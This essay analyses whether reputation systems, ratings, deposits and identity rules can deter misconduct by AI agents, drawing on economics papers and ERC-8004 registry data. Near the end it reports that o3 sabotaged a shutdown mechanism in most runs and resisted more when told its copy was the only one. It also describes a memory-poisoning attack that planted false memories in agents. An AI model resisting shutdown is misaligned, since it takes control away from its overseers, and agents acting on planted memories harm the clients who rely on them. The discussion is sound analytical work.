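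Holmström also considered a manager whose ability drifts over time. Employers then always have more to learn about it, so the manager keeps working to impress them. A network can get a similar result by giving old ratings less weight. Heitz and König (2009), in *Reputation in Multi Agent Systems and the Incentives to Provide Feedback*, describe a mechanism that multiplies past experience by a factor between 0 and 1 as time passes. With a factor of 0.9 per job, all the ratings together never weigh more than ten new ones, so the latest job always counts for at least a tenth of the total.

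Fading old ratings gives operators more reason to take care, but it makes the record a poorer guide for choosing among agents that don't change. If an agent works the same way every time, its first hundred ratings are as informative as its latest, and a client who wants to pick the best agent should use them all.

### When an honest agent gives the wrong answer

Career concerns at least encourage useful effort, but Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in *Bad Reputation* (2003) that concern for reputation can lead an honest expert to give bad advice. Their example is a car mechanic choosing between a tune-up and a new engine, but the reasoning also applies to translation.

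Suppose clients already have a Polish version of their manual and ask an agent whether it needs a light edit or a full retranslation. Half of the manuals need a light edit, and the other half need a full retranslation. A client gains 20 dollars from the right advice and loses 40 from the wrong advice. Nine in ten agents are honest, meaning they want each client to get the right service and also want to keep working. One in ten is crooked and always recommends the full retranslation, which pays more. Later clients can see what an agent recommended but not whether it was right.

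An honest agent recommends retranslation half the time and a crooked one every time, so each such recommendation doubles the odds, in clients' eyes, that the agent is crooked. Those odds start at 1 to 9. If an honest agent happens to get four manuals in a row that need retranslating, and says so each time, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or a 64% chance that it is crooked. Clients break even when that chance is two thirds, so they would still hire the agent if they could count on honest agents to advise correctly. A fifth recommendation would raise the chance to 78%, and nobody would hire the agent again.

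The fifth manual also needs a full retranslation. If the agent tells the truth, it loses all its future work. If it recommends a light edit, this client loses 40 dollars, but the agent proves it isn't crooked, since crooked agents never recommend light edits. An agent that values its future work enough will recommend the light edit.

The fifth client can predict that, whatever the manual needs, an honest agent will at this point recommend a light edit and a crooked one will recommend retranslation. Either is right half the time, so the client would expect to lose 10 dollars by hiring and doesn't hire.

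But then four recommendations in a row are enough to end the agent's business. The fourth job becomes its last chance to prove its honesty, so the fourth client has the same reason not to hire it. This argument applies to each earlier job, back to the first, so nobody hires any agent, even though 90% of them are honest. This happens only because the agent cares about its future. An honest agent with no interest in later clients would give the right advice.

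In the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) classes such cases as "pandering", where reputation rewards the wrong kind of effort. A rated AI agent could face the same pressure whenever the right action resembles what a bad agent would do. For example, it might need to ask for more time, turn down a job it can't do well, or tell a client that the cheap option won't work.

The trap depends on clients never finding out whether the advice was right. If an independent validator later checked a sample of the manuals, a justified retranslation would no longer count against the agent. Ely and Välimäki also showed that the loss is avoidable when the client, like the expert, is in a long-term relationship.

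### Clients who can't judge the work

The manufacturer who reads no Polish can't tell a good translation from a bad one even after paying for it. Economists call such a product a credence good, a term that Dulleck, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, traces to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. Earlier work had distinguished goods that buyers can inspect before they pay, such as clothes, from goods whose quality they learn by using them. The buyer of a credence good may never learn whether the service was the right one. Much of what people would delegate to an AI agent, such as legal drafting and security reviews, is at least partly a credence good.

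Clients who can't judge the substance will rate what they can see. Suppose a careful version of the translation agent makes 2 serious errors in 100 translations, but its layout is plain and 5 clients in 100 mark it down for that. A careless version makes 20 serious errors but produces beautiful files. If clients notice one serious error in ten, the careful agent gets about five bad ratings per hundred jobs and the careless one gets two.

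An operator who tries both versions and keeps the better-rated one will keep the careless agent, without meaning to deceive anyone. Clients who choose by rating will make the same mistake. If a developer trained a new model to earn high ratings on such jobs, the model would learn to favor polish over checking. Each step rewards agents for pleasing raters, and anyone who watches only the scores may mistake this for steady improvement.

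Zhou and Ackerman's contest gives a hint of how this can happen. The models they urged to do their best wrote essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. Some of the changes were substantive, such as more concrete action items in the incident reports. In the translations, the measured features that improved and that the judges favored were fluency and clear structure, but a translation can have both and still get a safety warning wrong.

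Ratings also become less informative when nearly everyone gives high ones. Hu and colleagues cite research on Airbnb, where almost all listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars and much of the rise in scores comes from laxer standards rather than better service. Such closely bunched scores make it hard to choose between good and excellent agents, and give an operator little reason to pay for work that is better than acceptable. A conspicuous failure can still hurt an agent's standing, because a single one-star rating among nineteen five-star ratings lowers its average to 4.8, which may put it below most of its rivals.

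### Paying raters to tell the truth

A client who can judge the work may still have no reason to report on it honestly, particularly if the client is an agent competing in the same market. *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, by Jurca and Faltings, points out that any report a software agent makes helps the competitors who read it. A good report also raises another agent's standing relative to the reporter's own, and may increase demand for a supplier the reporter wants to use again. A false bad report can be profitable because it lowers the other agent's relative standing and may reduce that demand. Heitz and König add that feedback is a public good, because its author bears the burden of providing it and everyone else benefits for free.

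Jurca and Faltings propose broker agents that sell an agent's record to anyone about to deal with it and buy a report from them afterwards. The broker can't check whether a report is true, so it pays only if the report matches the next one about the same agent. Payments are in a separate currency, and a rater who repeatedly goes unpaid eventually can't afford to use the service.

Suppose a client gets a bad translation from an agent it knows nothing about. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next translation will also be bad is now two thirds. If the next client reports truthfully, "bad" is the report most likely to match the next client's, so the first client does best by reporting truthfully too.

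Paying clients when their rating matches the next client's no longer encourages honesty once the agent's habits are well known. Suppose everyone knows that an agent makes serious errors in 20 of 100 translations, scattered at random. A client who has just found an error still expects the next client to receive a good translation four times in five. Reporting "good" is therefore more likely to earn the payment, and a client who wants the money will hide the error. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment formula can solve this when raters know how often an agent behaves well and its past actions don't affect its next one. The client then expects the same future reports whatever it has just seen, which leaves nothing to check its report against.

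Their own payment rule works in the long run if a good job is more likely than not to be followed by another good one, and a bad job by another bad one. This could hold for an agent whose operator has switched it to a much worse model, but it doesn't hold for an agent with fixed weights that makes occasional, unconnected errors, which is the ordinary case for a translation agent. The scheme would therefore be better at exposing a lasting collapse in quality than at collecting honest reports of single mistakes.

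Raters can also match each other without telling the truth. If they all always reported "good", every report would earn its payment and none would be informative. Jurca and Faltings calculate that when some raters lie, honest reporting remains the better choice as long as fewer than half of all reports are false. For example, 60% of raters could lie 80% of the time, which would make 48% of the reports false.

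### What agent registries have collected

The ERC-8004 registries pay nothing for truthful feedback and let almost anyone leave it. Xiong and colleagues examined the resulting feedback as of 13 May 2026. Its values don't all measure the same thing. On Base, 764 entries had values above 100, and 730 of these recorded revenue in dollars. All 2,946 entries tagged "trade" on Base were zero, and all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" were one. Averaging only entries with the same tag doesn't always help. Among 19 entries tagged "review" on Ethereum, the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

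*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) makes the early records available for research and presents their many-sided feedback as one of their attractions. But a client program that averages the feedback values will get a meaningless result.

It is also unclear how many reviewers had ever been customers. Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the type of dollar-token transfer that the agents' usual payment protocol uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some services are free, so the other reviews aren't necessarily invented, but the ledger contains no evidence to support most of them.

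Changing an agent's score costs very little. The contract's built-in summary is a plain average and accepts enormous values, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring the agent with 1,552 near-perfect entries down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent that, but people could still inflate scores with ordinary high ratings. An agent with five ratings that average 88 needs only one rating of 100 to reach 90, and Xiong and colleagues found that one top rating was enough to bring the median agent to that level. Posting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there had received 70 cents in traceable payments, about 259 times the cost of the rating.

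The proposers expected clients to judge the reviewers, but according to Xiong and colleagues, the services that would rate those reviewers don't exist yet. Such services would have a lot of feedback to check, because reviewers whose wallets trace back to a shared source of funds wrote 92.6% of the scored feedback on Base. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since unrelated reviewers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. But if 55% of those entries were false, more than half of all scored feedback on Base would be false, and even the payments Jurca and Faltings propose would no longer favor an honest rater.

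## Identities that can be dropped, multiplied or sold

Nobody can tell from the ledger whether the reviewers on Base are many customers or a few people with many wallets, because a new wallet costs almost nothing and need not be traceable to a person. The argument's third premise is that nobody can shed a bad record or fake a good one cheaply. When names are cheap, an operator can abandon one with a bad record and return under another, which is called whitewashing. He can run many names and have them praise each other, a form of Sybil attack. He can also buy a name that someone else has made valuable through careful work.

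### Why newcomers have to pay

Suppose clients catch the translation agent skipping its second check, and the operator registers it again under a new name. If clients treated new names no worse than established ones, the operator would lose nothing and could skip the check on every job from then on. Clients can't tell his new name from an honest beginner's, so they can deter him only by treating all new names worse.

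As before, a careful job earns 2 dollars, skipping the check saves 10, and the chance of another job after each one is 0.9. An established agent that works carefully can expect to earn 20 dollars in total from its current and future jobs. If starting under a new name costs D dollars compared with keeping a good one, an operator who skips the check gains 10 dollars now and loses D if another job comes. Skipping the check stops being profitable once 0.9 × D reaches 10, which makes D about 11.11 dollars. Clients could impose that cost by paying an unknown agent 48.89 dollars for its first job and 60 for each later one.

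An honest beginner also has to pay this. Its operator loses 9.11 dollars on the first job and can expect to earn 8.89 dollars over the agent's life, instead of 20. A cheat pays again after every offence, which cancels the gain from cheating. If clients caught only half of all cheating, D would have to be 22.22 dollars, more than an honest agent can expect to earn in total, so no honest operator would join.

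Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a community could avoid this loss by choosing more carefully whom to distrust. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other player loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones join. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but any player can take a new name for free.

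If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous round, and nobody would gain by cheating. That rule fails when new names are free, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. Players could instead trust newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round. This works in a community that never makes mistakes, but in a large one, somebody will press the wrong key, lose a connection or make trouble for fun in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be trusted.

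The arrangement that survives is what Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will soon be established themselves. If one player in ten leaves each round, established players cheat newcomers about 58% of the time under their formula, and the average player loses about half a point out of a possible lifetime total of ten. They prove that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) does significantly better. The proof applies to large populations in which each player rarely makes mistakes but someone is always making one.

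A loss of 5% is modest, and how much of it is waste depends on the form it takes for newcomers. When an unknown translation agent works at a discount, its client keeps the difference. If a network gives unknown agents only trivial jobs, they may lose just as much without anyone else gaining. Friedman and Resnick make a similar comparison and find that such slow starts are less efficient than having newcomers pay dues to established members.

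### Charging for names, or rationing them

A network could instead charge for each name, and clients could then trust newcomers from the first day. But a fee hurts some people more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider poor players, who value a dollar at one point, and rich players, who value it at a hundredth of a point. If one player in ten leaves each round, the fee has to be about $111 to make a rich player prefer keeping an old name to cheating and buying a new one. A poor player expects only ten points from a lifetime of cooperation, so he stays out at that price. The best single fee will often exclude some honest people and still be too low to deter the richest.

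Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which an intermediary issues each person one special name per community, for life, and members distrust anyone without one. The intermediary could avoid learning which name belongs to whom by using a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that resembles signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Newcomers would then owe no dues, and members could stay anonymous.

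One name per person makes sense for human members, but software has no equivalent unit, since one set of weights can run as a thousand agents. The intermediary would have to identify the operators first, then limit how many names each one gets.

### Many names, one owner

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows how hard it is, without a trusted agency, for a computer on a network to tell whether two strangers are really two parties. The computer can test them itself or rely on the word of others.

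The only direct test of whether names belong to different parties is a task that one party couldn't do alone. For example, the computer checking the names might send each one a puzzle at the same moment and allow a minute for the answers. But a party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can answer for a hundred names. If the puzzles go out at different times, it can answer for any number of names in turn.

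Having existing members vouch for new ones does little to stop one party from holding many names. Suppose a network admits any name that ten existing members vouch for. A group that controls ten names can then vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a single weak machine can gain many names if members don't all run their tests at once, because it can present a different name to each group of ten, for a total of 100 names in a network of 1,000 honest members.

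Douceur concludes that a network without an authority can exclude false identities only under conditions that no large system could meet. Members would need nearly equal resources, they would have to test all identities simultaneously, and each identity would need more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. Equal resources are especially unlikely among AI agents, whose operators range from a student with a laptop to a company with a data center. Douceur also observes that some networks implicitly depend on an authority, such as the body that allocates internet addresses or the firm that builds keys into hardware.

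A network might not need to know who is who if false names couldn't affect how it scores agents. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of scoring methods can't meet this condition. Loiseau (2016) summarizes the theorem in the lecture slides *Network Economics* as saying that no symmetric reputation function is "rank-sybilproof".

A reputation function here is any formula that scores every participant from the record of who rated whom. It is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so swapping two participants' names throughout the record swaps their scores. It is rank-sybilproof if no participant can move up the ranking by adding false names. The theorem does not cover trivial functions, which give everyone the same score.

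To see why this holds, suppose a network has 100 participants and agent A ranks above agent B. B's operator creates 100 new names and has them rate each other in the same pattern as the real participants, so that each real participant has a double. The formula depends only on the pattern of ratings, so A's double must get the same score as A. B's operator now owns a name that ranks level with A, and didn't need to know anything else about the formula.

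A symmetric method cannot start from particular participants, such as a list of trusted reviewers or those the person asking has dealt with before. A plain average of all feedback is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links among them. But if the translation client counts only ratings from ten firms it already knows, the doubles gain nothing, because those firms never rated them.

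Loiseau mentions another way around this problem, maximum flow, which treats each rating as a pipe and measures how much trust can flow from the client to the agent. The operator can connect his false names with pipes as wide as he likes, but the client's trust must still pass through the few pipes that lead from real participants to him. If those carry three units, none of his names can score more than three. But a thousand names might each score three, so the method is less useful if every name with that score gets a free trial or an advance payment.

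*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* credits Cheng and Friedman with showing that certain asymmetric methods are Sybil-proof. It also finds that an impossibility result by Seuken and Parkes does not hold under a stricter definition of how an attacker benefits. Some of the field's pessimism therefore depends on what counts as a successful attack.

For ERC-8004, the theorem means that operators can always use false names to manipulate a single public score that gives nobody's judgement special weight. Clients can avoid this by choosing which reviewers to trust, as the proposers expected them to. But this again puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because an agent has no score until a trusted reviewer has hired it, however good its work. If clients don't choose, an operator can get standing more cheaply from false names than from second checks.

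### Buying a good name

An operator can also buy a good record from its owner. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that summarises their past. In this model, when clients can't see changes of ownership, names are always traded, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Roughly speaking, if only good firms bought good names, clients would trust any firm that had one, so bad firms would want one too.

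In the translation network, a careless buyer may even be willing to pay more for a well-rated name than a careful buyer would. Suppose the well-rated name brings forty jobs a month and a new one brings ten. A buyer who skips every check earns 12 dollars a job, or 480 dollars in the first month, compared with 120 under a new name. The well-rated name is therefore worth 360 dollars to him even if he ruins it by the end of the month. A careful buyer earns 2 dollars a job, so the name brings him only 60 dollars more a month, and he would have to keep it for six months to gain as much.

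An operator who can sell a good record may also have a reason to work carefully on his last job, when the record would otherwise be of no use to him. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) studied sellers who can sell their names when they retire, and Friedman and Resnick say this maintains the incentive to cooperate before leaving. For this to work, the price of a name has to depend on the quality of the work, as it does in the related *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), where prices rise after a success and fall after a failure.

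In the translation example, skipping the check on the last job raises the chance of a serious error by 18 percentage points. If clients spot every such error and one bad rating lowers the name's price by 60 dollars, skipping the check saves the seller 10 dollars but lowers the expected sale price by 10.80 dollars. The seller therefore checks the last job too, even if the buyer is the man who plans to skip every check.

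Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that when owners can sell their trademarks, good work earns them less while they are in business and more when they sell. All of them end up worse off, because part of the reward comes later, when it is worth less to them. Trademark sales also typically reduce the number of new firms, and banning them improves welfare when entry is expensive.

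Agent identities in ERC-8004 are transferable, and the feedback goes with the token. The public ledger records each transfer, so in principle a client's software could notice a change of owner and discount the older ratings, which clients in Tadelis's model can't do. But a seller can avoid leaving this record by handing over control of the account that holds the token, or by selling the company that owns it.

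Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, proposes "Agentbound Tokens", identity tokens that can't be transferred from one agent to another. He describes the framework as purely theoretical. It also includes an exception under which an agent might lease its safety-certified token to others for a fee while remaining liable for what they do. A client would then still see a record that someone else had earned.

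### When a good reputation becomes worth spending

So far the gain from cheating once has stayed at 10 dollars, however well known the agent becomes. Gatta and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model the agent collects a fee on its business, v, which grows with its reputation level F and maturity M. The agent also handles its clients' money, so a better reputation gives it more to steal.

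In each period the agent either works honestly or takes the money, whichever earns it more over its whole future. If it works honestly, it earns a fee f on each unit of business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which affects its later score. If it takes the money, it gets a share s of the business in hand, where s is larger than f. It then pays a restart cost, including the cost of registering a new identity and getting back into business, and begins the next period with a very low F and M.

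The comparison is simplest when reputations change so slowly that each period's work hardly affects them. If d again measures how much the next period counts, the two courses are worth

honest work: f × v / (1 − d)

taking the money: s × v − restart cost + value of a fresh start

More business raises the payoffs from both cheating and honesty. It makes cheating relatively more attractive if s, the amount the agent can steal from each unit of business, is greater than f / (1 − d), the total fees it would earn by keeping that unit. If s is smaller, more business makes honesty relatively more attractive. A reputation that brings in more business can therefore encourage either cheating or honesty.

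Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 6%, a stealable share of 70% and a restart cost of 5% of the most business an agent can have in one period. An agent that restarts gets 1% of that maximum. Putting these numbers into their formula gives the following results, with and without the restart cost.

| How much the next period counts | With the restart cost | With no restart cost |
|---|---|---|
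| d = 0.9 | Honest up to 45% of the largest business, cheats above that | Cheats at every level |
| d = 0.95 | Honest at every level | Cheats below 27% of the largest business, honest above that |

When d is 0.9, all future fees from a unit of business are worth 60 cents, while a thief gets 70 cents per unit. The restart cost keeps small agents honest because they hold too little to make theft worthwhile, but an agent whose business is more than 45% the size of the largest earns more by stealing. When d is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, so having more business makes an agent more honest. If restarting is also free, a small agent earns more by stealing under one new name after another than by working, while an agent with a lot of business would lose too much in future fees.

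Within a year, a better reputation could give the translation agent's operator a reason to steal from clients. Suppose clients start sending the agent money to pay a printer, at first 10 dollars a job. With forty jobs a month, it holds 400 dollars at a time. If the operator expects to stay for a year, keeping the agent's name is worth 720 dollars more to him than starting again as a newcomer, so he leaves the money alone. After a year of good ratings, the agent has sixty jobs a month, and clients trust it with 50 dollars for each. It now holds 3,000 dollars, while its advantage over a newcomer for the next year is fifty extra jobs a month at 2 dollars each, or 1,200 dollars. The operator would now gain more by taking the money and starting again under a new name.

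This example goes slightly further than the model, in which the stealable share stays the same as the business grows. In practice, clients may well trust a highly rated agent with more money per job, which would make theft tempting sooner. The dues that deterred a careless translator wouldn't deter this thief either. Starting afresh would be expensive enough to do so only if honest newcomers also had to give up more than 3,000 dollars, which few could afford.

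If bad conduct lowers its score only a little, a cheat may do better to keep its old name, with its long record, than to take a new one. Gatta and colleagues prove that, other things equal, an agent with an established reputation finds cheating at least as attractive when it can keep a damaged name as when it must start again. In their computer solutions, cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when a restart is compulsory. A network that can reliably detect a theft should therefore make the thief give up its name, since a bad rating added to 1,552 good ones would do it little harm.

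The formula behind the table is accurate only when reputations change slowly. In the computer solutions, the boundary between honest work and cheating almost matches the formula when each new period makes up 0.1% of the score and the record. As that share rises to 10% or 20%, the boundary moves away from the formula, and the simple rule that more reputation always encourages cheating, or always discourages it, also starts to fail.

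Gatta and colleagues report no data on how real agents behaved, so their results describe the incentives of an agent that always follows the best plan for its whole future.

### What a deposit adds, and what it costs

Deposits can help when operators are able to abandon a name, because an operator who does so leaves the money behind. Gatta and colleagues let the network require a deposit equal to a fixed share of the business an agent handles. With their usual numbers, and assuming each locked dollar costs its owner 3 cents a period in lost earnings, an agent that gives no weight to the future must deposit about 61% of the business it handles for theft to be unprofitable.

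An agent with a reputation to protect needs a much smaller deposit. In the case where agents above 45% of the largest business would steal, a deposit of about 8% stops all of them. Reputation and deposits work well together because the prospect of future fees provides most of the deterrence, and the deposit only has to cover the rest.

Honest agents bear the cost of locking up money, which they have to do in every period. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it. A good rating is valuable because it brings more business, and that business is less profitable when each new job ties up more money. The researchers recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft, and suggest paying interest on it or accepting deposits in assets that have few other uses.

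Suppose the network makes the translation agent's operator lock up 60 dollars for a month on every job, and he could have earned 1% a month on that money. His profit on a careful job falls from 2 dollars to 1.40. A bad record that loses him three jobs in four now costs him 1.05 dollars for each job he could have expected, or 9.45 dollars over nine jobs. That is less than the 10-dollar cost of the second check, which was worth paying when the loss was 13.50 dollars. The deposit therefore stops him stealing the printer's money but also makes him stop checking the translation.

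The network could avoid this by confiscating deposits for bad translations too, but somebody would have to decide which translations were bad. Friedman and Resnick make this point about deposits in general, and see an advantage in plain entry fees because they require no such judgment. A program can establish that a printer never received his money more easily than that a safety warning is wrong in Polish, so deposits are better suited to preventing theft than to improving quality.

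A deposit that is expensive to hold can also weaken the deterrent it is meant to provide. If locked money costs its owner enough, a larger deposit reduces the value of honest work by more than it reduces the gain from theft, at least for agents with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that this never turns an honest agent into a thief in the slow-moving case, but their result assumes that the locked money always costs less than the agent earns in fees. They don't examine the case where it costs more, in which a larger deposit could lead an honest agent to steal.

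Multiple names also cause problems for deposits. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, study blockchain networks whose validators also take on duties for other services. A dishonest validator can split into several identities and either keep some of them out of an attack or attack with several together. They prove that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both. The theorem covers validators rather than agents that sell work, but a network that takes deposits from agents would also have to consider how owners might divide their money among names.

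A deposit is easier on newcomers than a fee because honest operators get it back. But newcomers still have to find the money before they have earned anything, while established rivals can use past profits. An operator without savings might borrow the deposit or join a fund that puts up deposits for a hundred agents. If his agent steals, the lender or the fund loses the money, and he loses only what they can recover from him. A deposit deters misconduct by whoever owns the money, and the model doing the work doesn't own it in any of these arrangements.

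## Who bears the loss: the model, the running agent or the operator

A bad rating, like a forfeited deposit, deters only a party that loses something by it. The fourth premise is that the loss of standing falls on whatever chooses the agent's actions. That is easy to accept for a human translator, but when a language-model agent skips the second check, it is harder to say who or what is worse off.

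### What a bad rating changes

Suppose the agent leaves a doubtful term at line 340 of the safety manual, the client notices, and the agent's rating falls so far that it gets thirty fewer jobs a month.

The model weights don't change, and they run under many other names whose clients will never hear about the manual. The running instance, the one execution of the model that did this job, has no later jobs to lose because it ended when the agent delivered the translation, days before the rating.

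The persona is the character the model plays, such as the meticulous technical translator that the prompt describes. A bad rating doesn't necessarily follow this character, because any operator can paste the same description into a new agent with a clean record. Hu and colleagues also think personas change too easily for a reputation to attach to them. They cite a study in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.

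Clients hire the whole agent, including its name, prompt, memory, tools and code, and it does get fewer jobs. This is a loss to the agent only if it has some use for the jobs. If the operator takes all the earnings, and neither training nor the prompt gives the model any aim beyond the current job, the only effect on the agent is that it runs less often. The operator loses 60 dollars of profit a month.

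Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who made the choice, which can vary between decisions in the same job. If the operator removed the second check from the controlling code to save 10 dollars, he bears the loss from his own choice. If the code allowed the model to look up doubtful terms and the model didn't look up this one, the operator bears the loss from a choice he didn't make. He can still respond by rewriting the prompt, forcing the lookup in code or buying a better model, much as an employer can retrain or replace a careless employee.

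### A swapped model, a thousand copies and an erased memory

Suppose the operator builds up a 4.8 rating with a careful model and then switches to a cheaper, careless one. Hu and colleagues call this "config-swap laundering" and point out that it needn't be deliberate, because cloud providers routinely update models without notice and the ratings stay the same. The outdated record misleads clients, but it can still give the operator an incentive, because he chose the cheaper model and will lose the clients when they find out.

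Suppose the agent runs as a thousand copies under one name, each keeping its own earnings, and one copy skips the check to save $10. If the bad record reduces the group's later profit by $13.50, as before, and the copies share later jobs equally, the cheating copy loses 1.35 cents. It would run the check if it counted the whole group's earnings, but if it counted only its own, it would cheat every time. If all thousand copies did that, they would ruin the name's reputation.

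*How to Count AIs*, a law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one isn't enough, and Anna may even confess to Betty's offences. A penalty deters only when it falls on everyone who shares the offender's goals. A rating shared by a thousand copies is therefore fair if they all pursue one goal, but it won't deter them if each pursues its own.

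In the last case, the agent's memory contains a note about the bad rating and the jobs lost because of it, and the operator wipes the memory. The loss continues, because the rating is still on the ledger and clients still stay away, but the next instance doesn't know about it. Hu and colleagues describe a similar "virtual jail". An agent whose prompt tells it that it has been punished may write contritely about its past conduct, but it loses the lesson once the prompt is gone. The public record remains, so the controlling code could look up the agent's current rating before every job and put it in the prompt, along with the loss another complaint would cause.

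### The case that reputation can't work for agents

Hu and colleagues use cases like these to argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They describe reputation as a loop in which a community watches an actor, judges it, rewards or punishes it, and treats it accordingly the next time. They derive eight preconditions for this loop from work in economics, biology and computer science, and argue that four features of agents violate them.

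An agent's parts can be replaced separately while its name stays the same. A line of text can switch its persona, which may also drift during ordinary conversations. Someone can edit or delete any memory stored outside the fixed weights. An agent is also easy to copy and discard. Someone can even imitate a well-rated agent by training another model on its answers, which Hu and colleagues call "fork laundering".

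| What fails | Features responsible | Preconditions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Clients can't tell what they are rating | Replaceable parts, easy copying | A lasting identity; an identity that is costly to replace |
| Past conduct doesn't predict future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts | Continuity of behavior; repeated dealings with the same party; conduct that others can observe |
| Penalties don't improve conduct | Detachable memory, easy copying | Memory of past dealings; sensitivity to sanctions; others learning from the penalty |

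Together these failures produce what they call a credibility trap, in which a high score encourages clients to delegate more but gives them little information about the agent. They compare the problem to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several personality states with memory gaps between them, and courts have never settled whether to hold each personality or the whole person responsible. They think agents are a harder case because agents lack even the single body that such a patient has. They argue that all eight preconditions hold for humans because a human body persists, suffers and can't be easily duplicated.

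One proposal would replace reputation with constraints set in advance. Software would check a running agent's actions against its declared purpose and restrict or stop the agent when it deviates. The proposal also includes a cryptographic link between the agent's identity and the exact version of each of its parts.

The eight preconditions don't all serve the same purpose, though. Clients can use ratings to choose good agents even if no agent is sensitive to sanctions, and an operator can have reason to pay for the second check even if the model learns nothing. Several preconditions also depend on how a network is designed. Hu and colleagues attribute the success of RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated agents, to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of attackers. That is good evidence that reputation is harder to make work in open networks, but it also suggests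 that the use of language models isn't the whole obstacle.

Hu and colleagues argue that even if models are becoming more stable, that stability belongs to one configuration, which an operator can still replace. Models that keep learning after release might remember penalties, they say, but their behavior would also shift more. They accept that human identity may be fluid too, but note that nobody can copy a human, reset one to an earlier state or secretly swap one for another.

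The objection about corporations is harder to answer. Corporations have no bodies and replace their staff, yet they have reputations worth protecting. Hu and colleagues answer that a corporation's reputation ultimately rests on humans, since shareholders lose money and employees lose jobs. But the human behind the translation agent also loses money. By this reasoning, reputation can work for an agent as it does for a corporation, as long as somebody owns the agent and bears its losses.

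### Whether deterrence needs pain or a lasting change

Sanction sensitivity is the precondition most relevant to the fourth premise. Hu and colleagues argue that exclusion must hurt, because a punishment that changes nothing inside the agent can't deter it. They cite research in which social exclusion activated a brain region also involved in physical pain. An agent with fixed weights doesn't carry fear from one session to the next.

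This argument treats learning from a penalty and being deterred by one as the same thing. Reform does require a lasting change in the offender, but deterrence has to work before the offence, and it often works on people who have never been punished. A route planner set to minimise cost will avoid a 20-dollar toll road as soon as someone enters the toll in its map, without ever having paid the toll and without any change to its program.

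Arbel and colleagues argue that a legal penalty or a loss of reputation will influence a competent AI agent if it would really hinder the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while working. They reason that agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, for instance by moving a slow job to a faster machine, and that a penalty or a damaged reputation is another obstacle. They explicitly don't assume that the agent is conscious or afraid. To persuade doubters, they built an online simulation in which readers can change the penalties and watch models respond, but the article reports no results from it.

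Hu and Rong, two of the three critics of agent reputation, take the opposite view in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*. They argue that accountability needs "consequence reception", in which a penalty reaches a lasting entity, accumulates there and durably changes how it acts. They call the signal pain, without claiming that anything must feel it. Their evidence includes an experiment in which patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could explain the rules of a gambling task and predict what would happen, yet kept making harmful choices.

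The experiment does show that knowing about a loss isn't enough to avoid it. Something has to connect the knowledge to the choice, and in healthy people that may well be a bodily response learned from past losses. But the route planner's instruction to minimise cost makes the same connection. A model would need a goal, from its training or its prompt, that the loss of standing would hinder. The fifth premise concerns whether models have such goals, but it doesn't require the weights to change after each bad rating.

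A practical weakness of relying on anticipation is that somebody has to supply the information again for every job. The operator can leave it out, and an outsider may be able to falsify it. Hu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success just by sending them queries. An attacker could presumably plant a false memory that ratings no longer affect who gets hired.

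The instance that reads the warning also won't be the one that does next month's jobs. The loss matters to it only if its goal includes what happens to later instances. Arbel and colleagues use the philosophers' term "indexical" for goals that are satisfied only if the agent itself achieves them. For example, a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Losing later jobs could be a setback for an instance with the goal "this agent's clients get good translations", but not for one with the goal "I finish this translation".

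In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues find a hint in these experiments about which kind of goal models have. Some models may treat the survival of a copy as partly their own survival, or the dramatic wording may have made shutdown seem more important. The result is therefore weak support for the idea that an instance would protect a rating for its successors.

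### Binding the record to a configuration

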